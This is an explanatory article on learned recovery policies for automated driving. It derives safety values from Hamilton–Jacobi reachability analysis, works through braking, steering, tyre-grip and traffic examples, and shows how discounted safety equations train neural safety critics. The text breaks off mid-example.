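# Learned recovery policies for safe driving derived from reachability analysis

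## What a recovery policy is and what reachability analysis computes

A car can lose the ability to avoid a crash some time before it crashes. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that needs 25 metres to stop cannot avoid hitting a stopped lorry 20 metres ahead by braking alone. A recovery policy is a controller designed solely to act before the car reaches the point where it can no longer avoid a crash. When ordinary driving is heading for a collision, a spin or the edge of the road, the policy takes over the steering, throttle and brakes and brings the car back to a state from which ordinary driving can continue. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes where that point lies. Researchers can also use its equations as a training target for a neural network to produce a learned recovery policy.

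According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper on what AI safety can take from control engineering, the basic problem of all safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no constraint now may leave the system unable to avoid disaster later. So checking only for a collision now or in the next instant is too late.

### The task policy and the recovery policy

A policy is a rule that turns the car's situation into an action. The task policy does the ordinary driving. It follows the route, keeps to the lane and makes progress, and it may be a neural network trained on human driving, a planner that optimises a trajectory, or a hand-written controller. The recovery policy, also called the safety, backup or fallback policy, tries to keep the car safe rather than reach a destination. Papers usually connect the two through a safety filter, a runtime layer that checks each action the task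 policy proposes and alters or replaces any that are unsafe.

Training the first policy better does not easily remove the need for the second, because records of good driving contain little to learn recovery from. Competent drivers keep their distance and stay near the middle of the lane, so their logs contain many small corrections and hardly any skids caught in time. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) write that when the world evolves differently in deployment than in the training environment, the car ends up in regions where data are sparse and recovery actions too few, and it may lose the ability to return. The errors also compound, since a badly handled state tends to lead to one still further from the data.

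Guan and Li distinguish the states that a given policy can handle from the states that some policy could handle. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which it can keep the car safe forever without help. Outside this set, the policy will eventually drive the car into an unsafe state, even if the car is safe now. From some of these outside states, no controller can keep the car safe. From others, a different controller could bring the car safely back into the feasible set. These states make up the original policy's recoverable set, where a recovery policy is useful.

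### State, control, disturbance and failure

Computing any of this requires a mathematical description of the car. The state, x, is a list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what happens next. The control, u, is whatever the controller sets. The dynamics, f, give the rate at which the state changes.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on methods of this kind, use a small car on a race track as their running example. Its state has five numbers, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Its two controls are a forward acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s² and an angular acceleration between −π and π radians per second squared. The car must stay inside the track boundaries, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s and keep its turning rate within π/3 radians per second either way. Every state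 that breaks any of these conditions belongs to the failure set. Because of the minimum speed, stopping counts as failure. The car therefore cannot stay safe by braking to a halt, and a solver that computes its safe states will rule out some that an ordinary driver would think harmless.

The margin function, l(x), gives each state x a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. The size of the number measures how far away failure is. The usual choice is a signed distance, such as the gap in metres to the nearest obstacle.

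The disturbance, w, stands for everything the car does not control, including wind, grip, model errors and other drivers. The dynamics are then ẋ = f(x, u, w), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. An engineer has to specify which disturbances are possible, but not how likely each one is. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the standard tutorial, sets the problem up as a two-player game in which one player steers away from failure and the other steers towards it. At each instant, the second player sees the first player's choice and responds to it, without knowing future choices. The second player has this advantage because a guarantee must cover every possible disturbance, including one that happens by chance to be the worst for the chosen control.

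### The safety value

The safety value, V(x), is the smallest margin that the car will meet from state x onwards if it is controlled as safely as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible:

V(x) = max over u, min over w, of the smallest l(x(τ)) at any future time τ

If V(x) is zero or more, some way of driving keeps the car out of the failure set for good, and x belongs to the safe set. If V(x) is negative, x belongs to the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no way of driving can avoid failure within the time considered under the worst disturbance. (Some papers reverse the sign, and some count zero as failure.) The strict backward reachable set contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the horizon, whereas the tube covers failure at any moment up to then, which is what matters for safety.

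Braking for a stationary obstacle is the simplest case that shows the difference between the margin and the value. The state is the gap d and the speed v, the margin is the gap itself, and the only control is a deceleration between zero and a maximum a. A car that brakes as hard as it can covers v²/(2a) before it stops, so the smallest gap it will ever have is

V = d − v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. With a gap of 30 metres, V = +5, meaning the car can stop with five metres to spare. With a gap of 20 metres, V = −5, even though the car has not hit anything and the margin is still 20 metres. On ice, where the maximum deceleration is 2 m/s², the same car needs 100 metres to stop, so V for the 30-metre gap falls from +5 to −70.

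An engineer who knows only that the grip allows braking at somewhere between 2 and 8 m/s² has to treat grip as a disturbance and assume the worst case. At this speed, every gap below 100 metres then counts as unsafe, even on a dry road. Wide bounds make the analysis robust but also conservative, which is why Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, suggest recomputing the tube while driving to match the friction of the current road.

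The formula leaves out steering. A driver with a free lane alongside may be able to swerve when braking would fail. An analysis that includes steering would give a value at least as high, because extra controls can only add ways to avoid a collision. No such short formula is available once steering is included, so V has to be computed from a general equation.

Working backwards from failure rules out less than working forwards from the present. Forward reachability computes everywhere the other car could be, and the planner must avoid that whole region. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, point out that this ignores the car's own ability to react later. The region grows with the time horizon until there may be no road left to plan on. The backward computation allows for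 a reaction at every instant, so if the other car swerves, this one can swerve too.

### The equation behind the value

The computation starts with a finite horizon. Let V(x,t) be the smallest margin between time t and an end time T, again under the safest control and the worst disturbance. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives the condition that V has to meet in compact form:

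min { ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x,u,w) ,  l(x) − V(x,t) } = 0,  with V(x,T) = l(x)

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality. It looks forbidding, but each part has a plain meaning.

The gradient ∇V has one component for each state variable, which is the rate at which V changes as that variable increases. The dot product of ∇V and f is the rate at which V changes because the car is moving. The max and min select the control that raises V fastest and the disturbance that does most to lower it. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time when the state is held fixed. It is never negative, because as t approaches T the car has less time left in which to reach a dangerous state. The sum of the two terms is the total rate of change of V along a trajectory on which both the control and the disturbance are optimal.

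The other entry, l(x) − V(x,t), is the current margin minus the worst margin from now on. The worst margin is taken over a period that includes the present, so V cannot exceed l and the difference cannot be negative.

Setting the smaller of the two entries to zero therefore means that neither is negative and at least one is zero. If the worst moment lies ahead, l is larger than V, so the first entry must be zero and V stays constant while the car drives towards that moment as well as it can. If the worst moment is now, l equals V, and V can rise as the car gets away. *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (2022), a paper on walking robots, describes the l − V entry as making the value function "memorize" the closest approach. Without this entry, only the margin at the end time would matter, and a car that passed through the lorry and came out on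 the far side would qualify as safe.

A solver starts from the last condition, V(x,T) = l(x), and works backwards in time. This condition holds because, with no time left, the worst future margin is the present one. Wang and colleagues explain that, for many systems, V stops changing as the horizon grows, so the time derivative drops out and V becomes the V(x) in the previous section's formula for unlimited time.

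The safest control comes out of the same equation. It is the u that attains the maximum:

u_safe(x) = the u that maximises, over the worst w, ∇V · f(x,u,w)

In the braking example the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u, where u is the deceleration chosen. The gradient of V is 1 with respect to the gap and −v/a with respect to the speed. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s² the second number is −2.5, so one extra metre per second costs about two and a half metres of safety value. Multiplying out gives

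∇V · f = −v + v·u/a = −v(1 − u/a)

The maximum of this expression is zero, at u = a. Full braking is therefore the safest control, and it keeps V constant, as the equation requires while the worst moment is still ahead. At 20 m/s, half braking reduces V by ten metres every second and coasting reduces it by twenty, so the car with a five-metre margin can coast for only a quarter of a second before it can no longer avoid the lorry.

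Steering works in the same way. Bansal and colleagues consider a car that moves at constant speed and controls only its turning rate. In the product, that rate is multiplied by the derivative of V with respect to heading, so the safest control depends only on the derivative's sign. The car should turn as hard as it can in whichever direction raises V. Such all-or-nothing control is typical when the control enters the dynamics linearly, so a recovery policy that follows the gradient exactly will drive jerkily.

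The gradient of V does not exist at some points. Directly in front of a post, passing on the left and passing on the right may be equally good, and V has a crease there. Mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, to identify the right V despite the creases. At a crease like this one, the car can swerve either way, provided the controller settles on one side.

### What an exact solution guarantees

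If V is exact, a car that starts in the safe set and applies u_safe stays out of the failure set under any disturbance within the model's bounds. The safe set is also the largest set with this guarantee, so under the model, an intervention at its boundary is never premature.

If the model includes no disturbance, a negative value means that failure is certain. If it includes one, a negative value means that some disturbance exists that defeats every control, as *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) states. The actual wind or other driver may be less harmful than that disturbance, so giving up when V is below zero would be a mistake. Even when a crash is certain, braking is still worthwhile because it makes the crash less severe. In the opening example, full braking means the car hits the lorry at about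 9 m/s instead of 20, with a fifth of the energy.

A reader judging such a system should focus on the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the dynamics f are known and that controls and disturbances stay within closed, bounded sets, so it no longer applies if a gust or a patch of ice exceeds the assumed range. Bansal and colleagues also require f to be bounded and continuous, with small changes in state causing at most proportionate changes in motion. Hirsch and colleagues use somewhat weaker conditions, but neither set of conditions covers a wheel hitting a kerb, which makes the car's velocity jump. The car's state x must also be known, because the control law takes it as input. Finally, the failure set must include every failure that matters, because the proof doesn't cover any others.

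The result also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the computation looks. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the lorry and the horizon is one second. Under full braking the car travels 16 metres in that second, leaving a gap of 4 metres, so the one-second value is +4 and the state is classed as safe. The car hits the lorry about 0.4 seconds later. A finite horizon must be long enough for the dangerous manoeuvre to finish. Here the manoeuvre is braking to a stop, which takes 2.5 seconds on dry road and 10 on ice.

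### Why grid solvers stop at four or five dimensions

V can be written as a formula only in a few textbook cases, so solvers compute it numerically. They lay a grid over the state space, set V equal to l at every grid point, and step backwards in time. At each point, the solver estimates the gradient from the neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance, updates V, and caps the result so that it never rises from one step to the next. The solver stops when V no longer changes, and at runtime the car can quickly look up its state in the finished table.

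The cost lies in the number of grid points, which multiplies with every state variable. With 51 points along each axis it grows like this:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133,000 | 0.5 MB |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 MB |
| 5 | 345 million | 1.4 GB |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 GB |
| 7 | 897 billion | 3.6 TB |

Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that is among the fastest reported. On a workstation card with 20 GB of memory, it solves a three-dimensional pursuit problem at 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the whole table inside a control loop. A four-dimensional problem at the same resolution takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the time available in a 30 Hz loop. To bring that down to 16 milliseconds, they had to coarsen the grid to 31 points per axis. They acknowledge that computation still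 grows exponentially with dimension and that they "only move the constants". At 51 points per axis, a five-dimensional table would still fit in the card's memory, but a six-dimensional one would not.

This is why Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, put the limit for direct use of the method at four to five dimensions. This is a practical limit, and Leung and colleagues went past it for two cars interacting at close quarters, with the other driver's actions as the disturbance. An earlier version of that work, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), describes the automated car with a six-state model that includes sideways sliding and the other car with a simpler four-state model. Measuring position and heading relative to one car reduces the ten states to seven.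 For these seven, Leung and colleagues used a grid with 13 points along each of two axes and 9 along each of the other five, about ten million in all, and the computation took around 70 hours. Nine points give a coarse resolution for speed, and the result covers only one other car on an otherwise simple road.

Some systems have a structure that allows the problem to be split into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues report exact results from this approach for six- and ten-dimensional quadrotor models. Without such structure, the split is approximate and the computed safe set is smaller than necessary. A slow computation must also be done in advance, using assumed dynamics and bounds, and Chen and colleagues note that the stored result can be invalid or too cautious when it is used. A grid is infeasible for a policy that drives from a camera image, because the input has many thousands of pixel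 values.

### Learning in place of the grid

A neural network can represent V without a grid, using a fixed number of parameters, and training can concentrate on states that the car visits. Wang and colleagues classify the learning methods by what the engineer has available. If the dynamics are available as equations, the engineer can train a network to satisfy the variational inequality directly. If the car or simulator is a black box that accepts actions and returns new states, they recommend reinforcement learning.

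In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy picks an action based on the state, the simulator returns the next state, and a reward measures how good that step was. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted to count for less. The widely used actor-critic form has two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow a given state and action. The critic's estimate for one step should equal the reward just received plus its discounted estimate for the next step, so training adjusts the critic to reduce any mismatch. The actor is then adjusted towards actions with higher critic estimates. Both networks can be trained from recorded transitions between states, without the equations of motion.

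The safety value satisfies a consistency condition of its own, and this is what makes the connection possible. In discrete time and without disturbance, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, write it as

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

where x′ is the state that follows x under action u. The worst margin from here on is either the margin now or the worst margin from the best next state, whichever is smaller. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, this takes a minimum, and the difference has practical weight. A sum can offset one collision against a long stretch of good driving, whereas a minimum cannot. A critic trained on this condition, with a discount added so that training converges, is a safety critic: Q(x,u) estimates the safety value after taking action u in state x, and the actor trained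 against it is the recovery policy. Both networks are approximations, so the hard guarantee of the exact solution no longer holds for them.

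## Defining failure, the vehicle and the other road users

Before training, an engineer has to specify the margin function l(x), the dynamics f and the range of the disturbances. The network can at best reproduce the safety value that follows from those choices. If the margin function leaves out a type of failure, or the modeled car grips the road better than the real one, the recovery policy will act too late or not at all. If the modeled traffic is more hostile than real traffic, the recovery policy will take over from the task policy when the car is in no danger.

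### Distance to the road edge and to obstacles

The simplest margin for driving is the distance to the road edge. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, use it for a full-size car on closed tracks:

l(x) = w − |e|

Here w is half the width of the track at the car's position, and e is the distance of the car's centre of gravity from the centreline. The formula ignores the car's shape, so when l reaches zero, the centre of gravity is on the edge and about half the car is already over it. To keep the whole car on the road, an engineer has to subtract the distance that its body extends sideways, which depends on its heading. For a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, that distance is 1 metre when the car points along the road and about 1.8 metres when it has turned by 20 degrees. If the car is skidding at that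 angle and l is 1.5 metres, a corner is already off the road.

For obstacles, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, treat the car and the obstacle as rectangles that may point in different directions. They use the separating axis theorem. Two rectangles are apart exactly when their shadows along some direction are apart, and it is enough to check four directions, the length and width directions of each rectangle. Along a direction a, the overlap is

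h_a = ρ_car(a) + ρ_obs(a) − |a · (c_car − c_obs)|

where c is a rectangle's centre and ρ(a) is half the length of its shadow. The collision function h_env is the smallest of the four overlaps. Jiang and colleagues reverse the sign used so far, so a negative h is safe and l = −h.

Suppose both rectangles are 5 metres by 3, the size that Jiang and colleagues use, and lie parallel with their centres 12 metres apart along the road and 1 metre apart across it. The overlap along the road is 2.5 + 2.5 − 12 = −7, and across it 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = +2. h_env is the smaller number, −7, which matches the true gap of 7 metres. The sign of h_env is always right, but it can understate the gap. If the nearest corners are 3 metres apart along the road and 4 across, h_env is −4 although the gap is 5 metres. This error makes the car seem closer to the obstacle than it is, so it can cause an early intervention but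 not a missed collision.

Circles are quicker to check but fit a car less well. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a model car 1 metre long and 0.4 metres wide with two circles of radius 0.3 metres, centred 0.25 metres ahead of and behind the car's middle. The circles extend 10 centimetres beyond each side, a quarter of the car's width, but each corner of the car sticks out of them by 2 centimetres. A margin based on these circles can keep the car out of a gap it would fit through, and can also miss contact at a corner.

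### Why a car can clear an obstacle and still spin

A car that swerves around an obstacle has to steer one way and then back. The front tyres push the nose sideways and the body starts to rotate. The rear tyres then meet the road at an angle, called the slip angle, and produce a sideways force that resists the rotation. This works only while the force increases with the slip angle. On a slippery road the rear tyres soon reach their maximum force and can no longer balance the turning effect of the front axle. The car can start to spin after it has passed the obstacle, when a collision margin is large and growing.

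Jiang and colleagues therefore add a stability margin. They describe the car's motion by its sideslip angle, the angle between where it points and where it travels, and its yaw rate, the speed at which it rotates. Some combinations of the two die away by themselves and others grow. The function that separates them is

h_chassis = −[ C_f C_r (l_f + l_r)² + m v² (C_r l_r − C_f l_f) ]

where m is the mass, v the forward speed, and l_f and l_r the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses, the extra sideways force that each axle gains per unit of extra slip angle at that moment. The car is stable while h_chassis is negative.

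The test car of Jiang and colleagues has a mass of 2,178 kg, with l_f = 1.526 metres and l_r = 1.374 metres. With an illustrative stiffness of 100,000 newtons per radian for each axle, the formula gives a highest stable speed of about 50 m/s. If the rear tyres come close enough to their limit for C_r to halve, that speed drops to about 15 m/s, even if the car's distance to the obstacle stays the same.

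To merge the two functions, Jiang and colleagues first divide each by a positive constant, because one is in metres and the other is a very large number in different units. They then take a smooth maximum:

h̄_env = h_env / s_env,  h̄_chassis = h_chassis / s_chassis

h = (1/κ) · log( e^(κ·h̄_env) + e^(κ·h̄_chassis) )

The larger of the two terms dominates h, so h mainly reflects the worse danger. An exact maximum would have a kink where the two terms are equal, and the logarithm smooths it out. This smoothing always raises h above the exact maximum, by at most log(2)/κ. With κ = 10 and both scaled margins at −0.05, h is +0.02, so the state counts as a failure even though the car has neither hit anything nor become unstable. A larger κ reduces this error but makes the bend sharper. The constants s_env and s_chassis don't move either boundary, but they set how many metres of clearance are equivalent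 to a given amount of stability.

The combined margin still does not capture every failure. If the front tyres saturate before the rear ones, C_f goes to zero, the bracket stays positive and the car counts as stable, even though it continues straight regardless of steering. The safety value can still reflect this danger when an obstacle lies ahead, because the car will hit it. It cannot do the same for a road edge, because the merged h contains no road boundary and the six state variables on which Jiang and colleagues train the safety value do not include the car's position on the road. They penalise leaving the road separately when they train the driving policy.

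### Choosing a vehicle model

The kinematic bicycle model merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture Using a Kinematic Bicycle Model*, write it as

Ẋ = V cos(ψ + β),  Ẏ = V sin(ψ + β),  ψ̇ = (V/l_r) sin β

β = arctan( tan δ · l_r/(l_f + l_r) )

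with position X and Y, heading ψ, speed V and steering angle δ. The sideslip β depends only on the steering angle, so the model car follows the same circle at every speed. With the axle distances given above, 5 degrees of steering produce a radius of about 33 metres. At 10 m/s, that circle takes a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², which a dry road can supply. At 20 m/s it takes 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver, and the model car turns regardless.

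To find where the model becomes inaccurate, Polack and colleagues compared the steering angle it predicts for a bend with the angle needed in a much more detailed simulation. The two agreed when the sideways acceleration was below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. For the same car on a road with μ = 1, this limits the steering angle to about 8 degrees at 10 m/s and 2 degrees at 20 m/s. On a slippery road with μ = 0.3, the limit at 20 m/s is 0.6 degrees.

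A recovery policy often has to work beyond that limit. If an engineer uses the kinematic model without enforcing it, the computed safe set contains states from which only an impossible turn would save the car. *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) similarly warns that kinematic planners can produce infeasible paths when sideways acceleration is high. If the engineer enforces the limit, the model is valid but leaves half of the sideways grip unused, so the recovery policy will intervene in states from which a harder swerve would still have worked.

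A dynamic model with tyre saturation avoids both errors. Jiang and colleagues make sideways velocity and yaw rate part of the state and compute the tyre forces with the Fiala tyre model. In this model the sideways force rises with the slip angle, flattens, and stays constant once the whole contact patch slides. Its maximum is

F_y,max = √( (μF_z)² − F_x² )

where F_z is the load on the tyre and F_x the braking or driving force. A tyre that spends 80 per cent of its grip on braking has 60 per cent left for steering. The kinematic model has no such trade-off, so a policy trained on it can learn to brake and steer at full strength together, which a real car cannot do.

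The speed of the actuators also matters. Sahin and colleagues let the policy choose how fast the steering angle and the drive force change, but limit the steering to 0.6 radians per second. At that rate, turning the front wheels from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right takes almost 0.6 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels nearly 12 metres in that time. A model that lets the steering angle change instantly would put the last safe moment to swerve too late by that amount.

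More detailed vehicle models take more work to set up. *BayesRace* (2020), a study of autonomous racing, notes that the kinematic model needs only two lengths, which an engineer can measure directly, while the dynamic model needs several tests to identify tyre, drivetrain and friction parameters. At low speed, the extra detail adds little accuracy. The car in DualShield can turn at up to 60 degrees per second, which at 2 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of only about 2 m/s². A simple model is adequate there, but success in such a test is no evidence of how the car would perform in an emergency swerve on a motorway.

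### What the other drivers might do

Two cars travel at 20 m/s, one behind the other. When the leader brakes, the follower takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The follower travels 10 metres before braking and 400/12 = 33.3 metres while braking, 43.3 metres in all.

If the leader may brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, and the follower needs an initial gap of at least 43.3 − 25 = 18.3 metres. If the leader is predicted to brake at no more than 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, and the follower ends up further behind than it started. The cars are then closest while both are still moving. The gap shrinks by 0.5 metres during the reaction time and by another metre before their speeds match, so an initial gap of 1.5 metres is enough.

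| Assumed hardest braking by the leader | Gap the follower needs |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m |
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m |
| Stops dead, for example in a crash | 43.3 m |

A safety filter designed for a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² will override a task policy that follows at 15 metres, even if the leader drives gently. A filter designed for braking at 4 m/s² will allow a 10-metre gap, but if the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the follower will hit it at a relative speed of about 7 m/s. Neither filter accounts for a leader that stops instantly.

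With more than one other car, worst-case assumptions can leave no safe states. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, place an automated car between two human drivers. The car has a safe set when only the driver in front is hostile, but for the bounds they tested, the set is empty when the driver behind may also accelerate at will. The two drivers can then close the space between them whatever the automated car does. Training a recovery policy on that problem would mean labelling every state as unrecoverable. When they replaced the hostile follower with a standard car-following model whose reaction time was the only unknown, the car had a safe set again. They acknowledge that the model may not match the actual driver behind.

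In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to use prediction to set the bounds. They grouped the accelerations and turning rates in predicted trajectories, based on recorded traffic at a T-intersection and a roundabout, into six driving modes, such as slowing down or turning left. For each mode they computed a backward reachable tube, limiting the other car to that mode's range of accelerations and turning rates. A seventh tube used the car's physical limits, for behaviour that fitted none of the six modes. While driving, the automated car classified the latest prediction and looked up the matching tube instead of recomputing one, which takes hours.

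In six simulated cases at a target speed of 2 m/s, Li and colleagues counted 32 approaches within half a metre without a safety controller, two with the prediction-based controller and one with the worst-case controller. In one roundabout case, prediction reduced both the average deviation from the planned path and the time spent avoiding the other car by 37 per cent. But the simulated human car moved exactly as predicted, so these figures show the benefit of a perfect prediction and don't measure the harm from a wrong one. Their stated safety guarantee is the probability of the predicted trajectory multiplied by the probability of the mode, so two values of 90 per cent would give a guarantee of only 81 per cent.

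In one case at the intersection, the car did worse with prediction than without it. It dodged the oncoming vehicle but reached the kerb, where a separate kerb controller pushed it further from its route until it could no longer return. Li and colleagues had computed one safety value for the oncoming vehicle and one for the kerb, and the car followed whichever was lower at each moment. Each value is computed as if the car could devote all its steering and braking to a single danger, so both can be positive even when no single manoeuvre avoids both dangers, as with the car trapped between two drivers. If the computation is feasible, an engineer should therefore merge the margins before solving for V rather than compare separate values afterwards.

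Yang and colleagues' planner generates many candidate manoeuvres and refines them step by step, assuming that other cars hold their speed and direction. It uses a precomputed safety value to penalise candidates that pass through unsafe states. A filter then makes the smallest change to the chosen action that keeps this value from falling too fast, whatever the other cars do within their bounds.

They tested it on U-turns in simulated traffic at quarter scale, with two other cars that might yield, ignore the turning car or accelerate to block it. The results cover 100 trials, ten in each of ten random scenarios:

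| Method | Completed the turn | Collided | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of planner, distance penalty only | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s |
| Conventional optimising planner | 0% | 0% | – |
| Another sampling planner with the same safety value | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s |

The top and bottom rows use the same constant-speed prediction. The distance-only planner collided when a car accelerated against that prediction, and adding the safety value removed those collisions. With no collisions in 100 trials, the true rate could still be around 3 per cent, even if the trials were independent. The other cars also stayed within the model's bounds, which capped their turning at 10 degrees per second, whereas Li and colleagues took 11 degrees per second as typical of an ordinary left turn. The safety value covers only the next second, which is too short for the car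 to stop from any speed above 1 m/s at its maximum deceleration. Each planning step took 0.78 seconds on average to compute, but the planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the system would have to be much faster to run on a car.

Bounds can also follow the other driver's current behaviour. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, estimate the acceleration and steering of a small simulated vehicle and assume that both stay within 0.48 m/s² and 6 degrees of those estimates over the next 1.65 seconds. They also allow for errors of 10 to 18 per cent in the vehicle model. To save time, they compute only how far the vehicle could move in one direction, such as towards the automated car. This takes 0.15 seconds instead of 0.46, but it can underestimate the distance given by the full calculation by up to 4.8 per cent, which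 a planner should add back. The larger risk is that a driver goes from cruising to full braking within the 1.65 seconds, a change that the assumed range excludes.

### Changing the assumptions while driving

To avoid recomputing the safety value whenever the road or the grip changes, Sahin and colleagues trained a single network whose inputs are the state of the car, the road boundaries for the next 254 metres, a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0, and a number between 0 and 1 that scales the worst-case disturbance. In the car, the safety filter gives the network the current values and gets back the safety value for those conditions. On eleven simulated track layouts that were not in the training data, the filter kept a deliberately poor driving controller on the track in every trial. The car was on average only 0.09 m/s slower than with filters trained for each layout.

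Those trials gave the network the correct friction. Sahin and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed value is wrong, with 30 trials for each combination:

| True friction | Assumed friction | Trials in which the car left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors of up to about 0.1 in the assumed grip did no harm. With larger errors, overestimating grip was the greater danger on a slippery surface, because the filter intervened too little. Underestimating it was also dangerous. In the braking example, a low estimate could only make the car stop sooner, but with steering, grip also affects where the car goes, and a correction calculated for a slippery road can carry a car with good tyres off the other side. A single low value therefore cannot replace a worst case over a range.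 Sahin and colleagues tested such a worst case by taking the lowest safety value within 10 per cent of the assumed friction. This also kept the car on the track in every trial on the new layouts, at 12.7 m/s instead of 13.1, although they tested it only with ranges centred on the true value.

They then put the filter in a full-size electric car on a dry test area and told a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. The sessions used assumed frictions from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92, and the simulation had also shown no failures in that range. The tests included no other traffic and only two track shapes. The filter also needs a correct friction value from another source, and it assumes that friction stays constant over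 the 12 seconds that the safety value covers. At 20 m/s the car travels 240 metres in that time, so ice 50 metres ahead has no effect on the safety value until the friction input is updated.

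## Turning the reachability equation into a training target

Training a network on the condition V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) } can settle on a wrong answer if it uses the method that reinforcement learning uses for its critics. That method repeatedly computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimates and adjusts the left-hand side towards the result.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues removed the problem in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by adding a discount to the equation. They checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than the four or five that a grid can handle. Both Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues train their safety critics on a similar discounted equation.

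### Why the original equation has too many solutions

If a car is 5 metres from a wall and cannot move, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation reduces to V = min{5, V}. The correct answer is 5, but 0 and −50 also satisfy the equation. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that any constant below the lowest margin in the whole state space is likewise a solution.

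Grid solvers get the right solution because they start from V = l and work downwards. A neural network starts from random weights, and its estimates fluctuate during training. Suppose the network gives the stationary car a value of −3. The target is then min{5, −3} = −3, so the training error is zero and training doesn't correct the mistake.

### What the discount does

The discounted safety Bellman equation is

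V(x) = (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The second term contains the original rule, and the first mixes in a little of the present margin. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the drive continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ the drive ends here, and only the present margin counts. Otherwise the drive goes on and the original rule applies.

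For the stationary car with γ = 0.99, the equation becomes V = 0.05 + 0.99 · min{5, V}, and its only solution is V = 5. A mistaken estimate of −3 now produces a target of −2.92, and each update reduces the remaining error by one per cent.

The same thing happens in every state at once. If two sets of estimates for V differ by at most D in any state, they differ by at most γD after one update. The term (1 − γ) · l(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Choosing the best action and taking the minimum with the same l(x) cannot push the estimates further apart than D, and multiplying by γ then shrinks the difference. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point. Without the discount, the factor is 1, so the update may not bring the estimates closer together.

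The error shrinks slowly when γ is high. Reducing it to one per cent of its initial value takes up to 44 full updates at γ = 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

The simpler approach of discounting the margins themselves, as ordinary reinforcement learning discounts rewards, fails when the goal is to find a minimum. A margin of +5 would shrink towards zero the further ahead it lay, so a safe moment in the distant future would look worse than the same moment now and would be taken as the minimum. Akametalu and colleagues avoided this by first subtracting the largest possible margin from every margin, so that none is positive. Fisac and colleagues' equation doesn't need this subtraction.

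### A doomed car, worked by hand

Suppose that, whatever it does, a car's margin will be 10 now, 6 at the next step, then 2, then −1 for ever. Its true safety value is −1 in all four states. The discounted values follow by working backwards. With γ = 0.9:

- The last state has V = −1.
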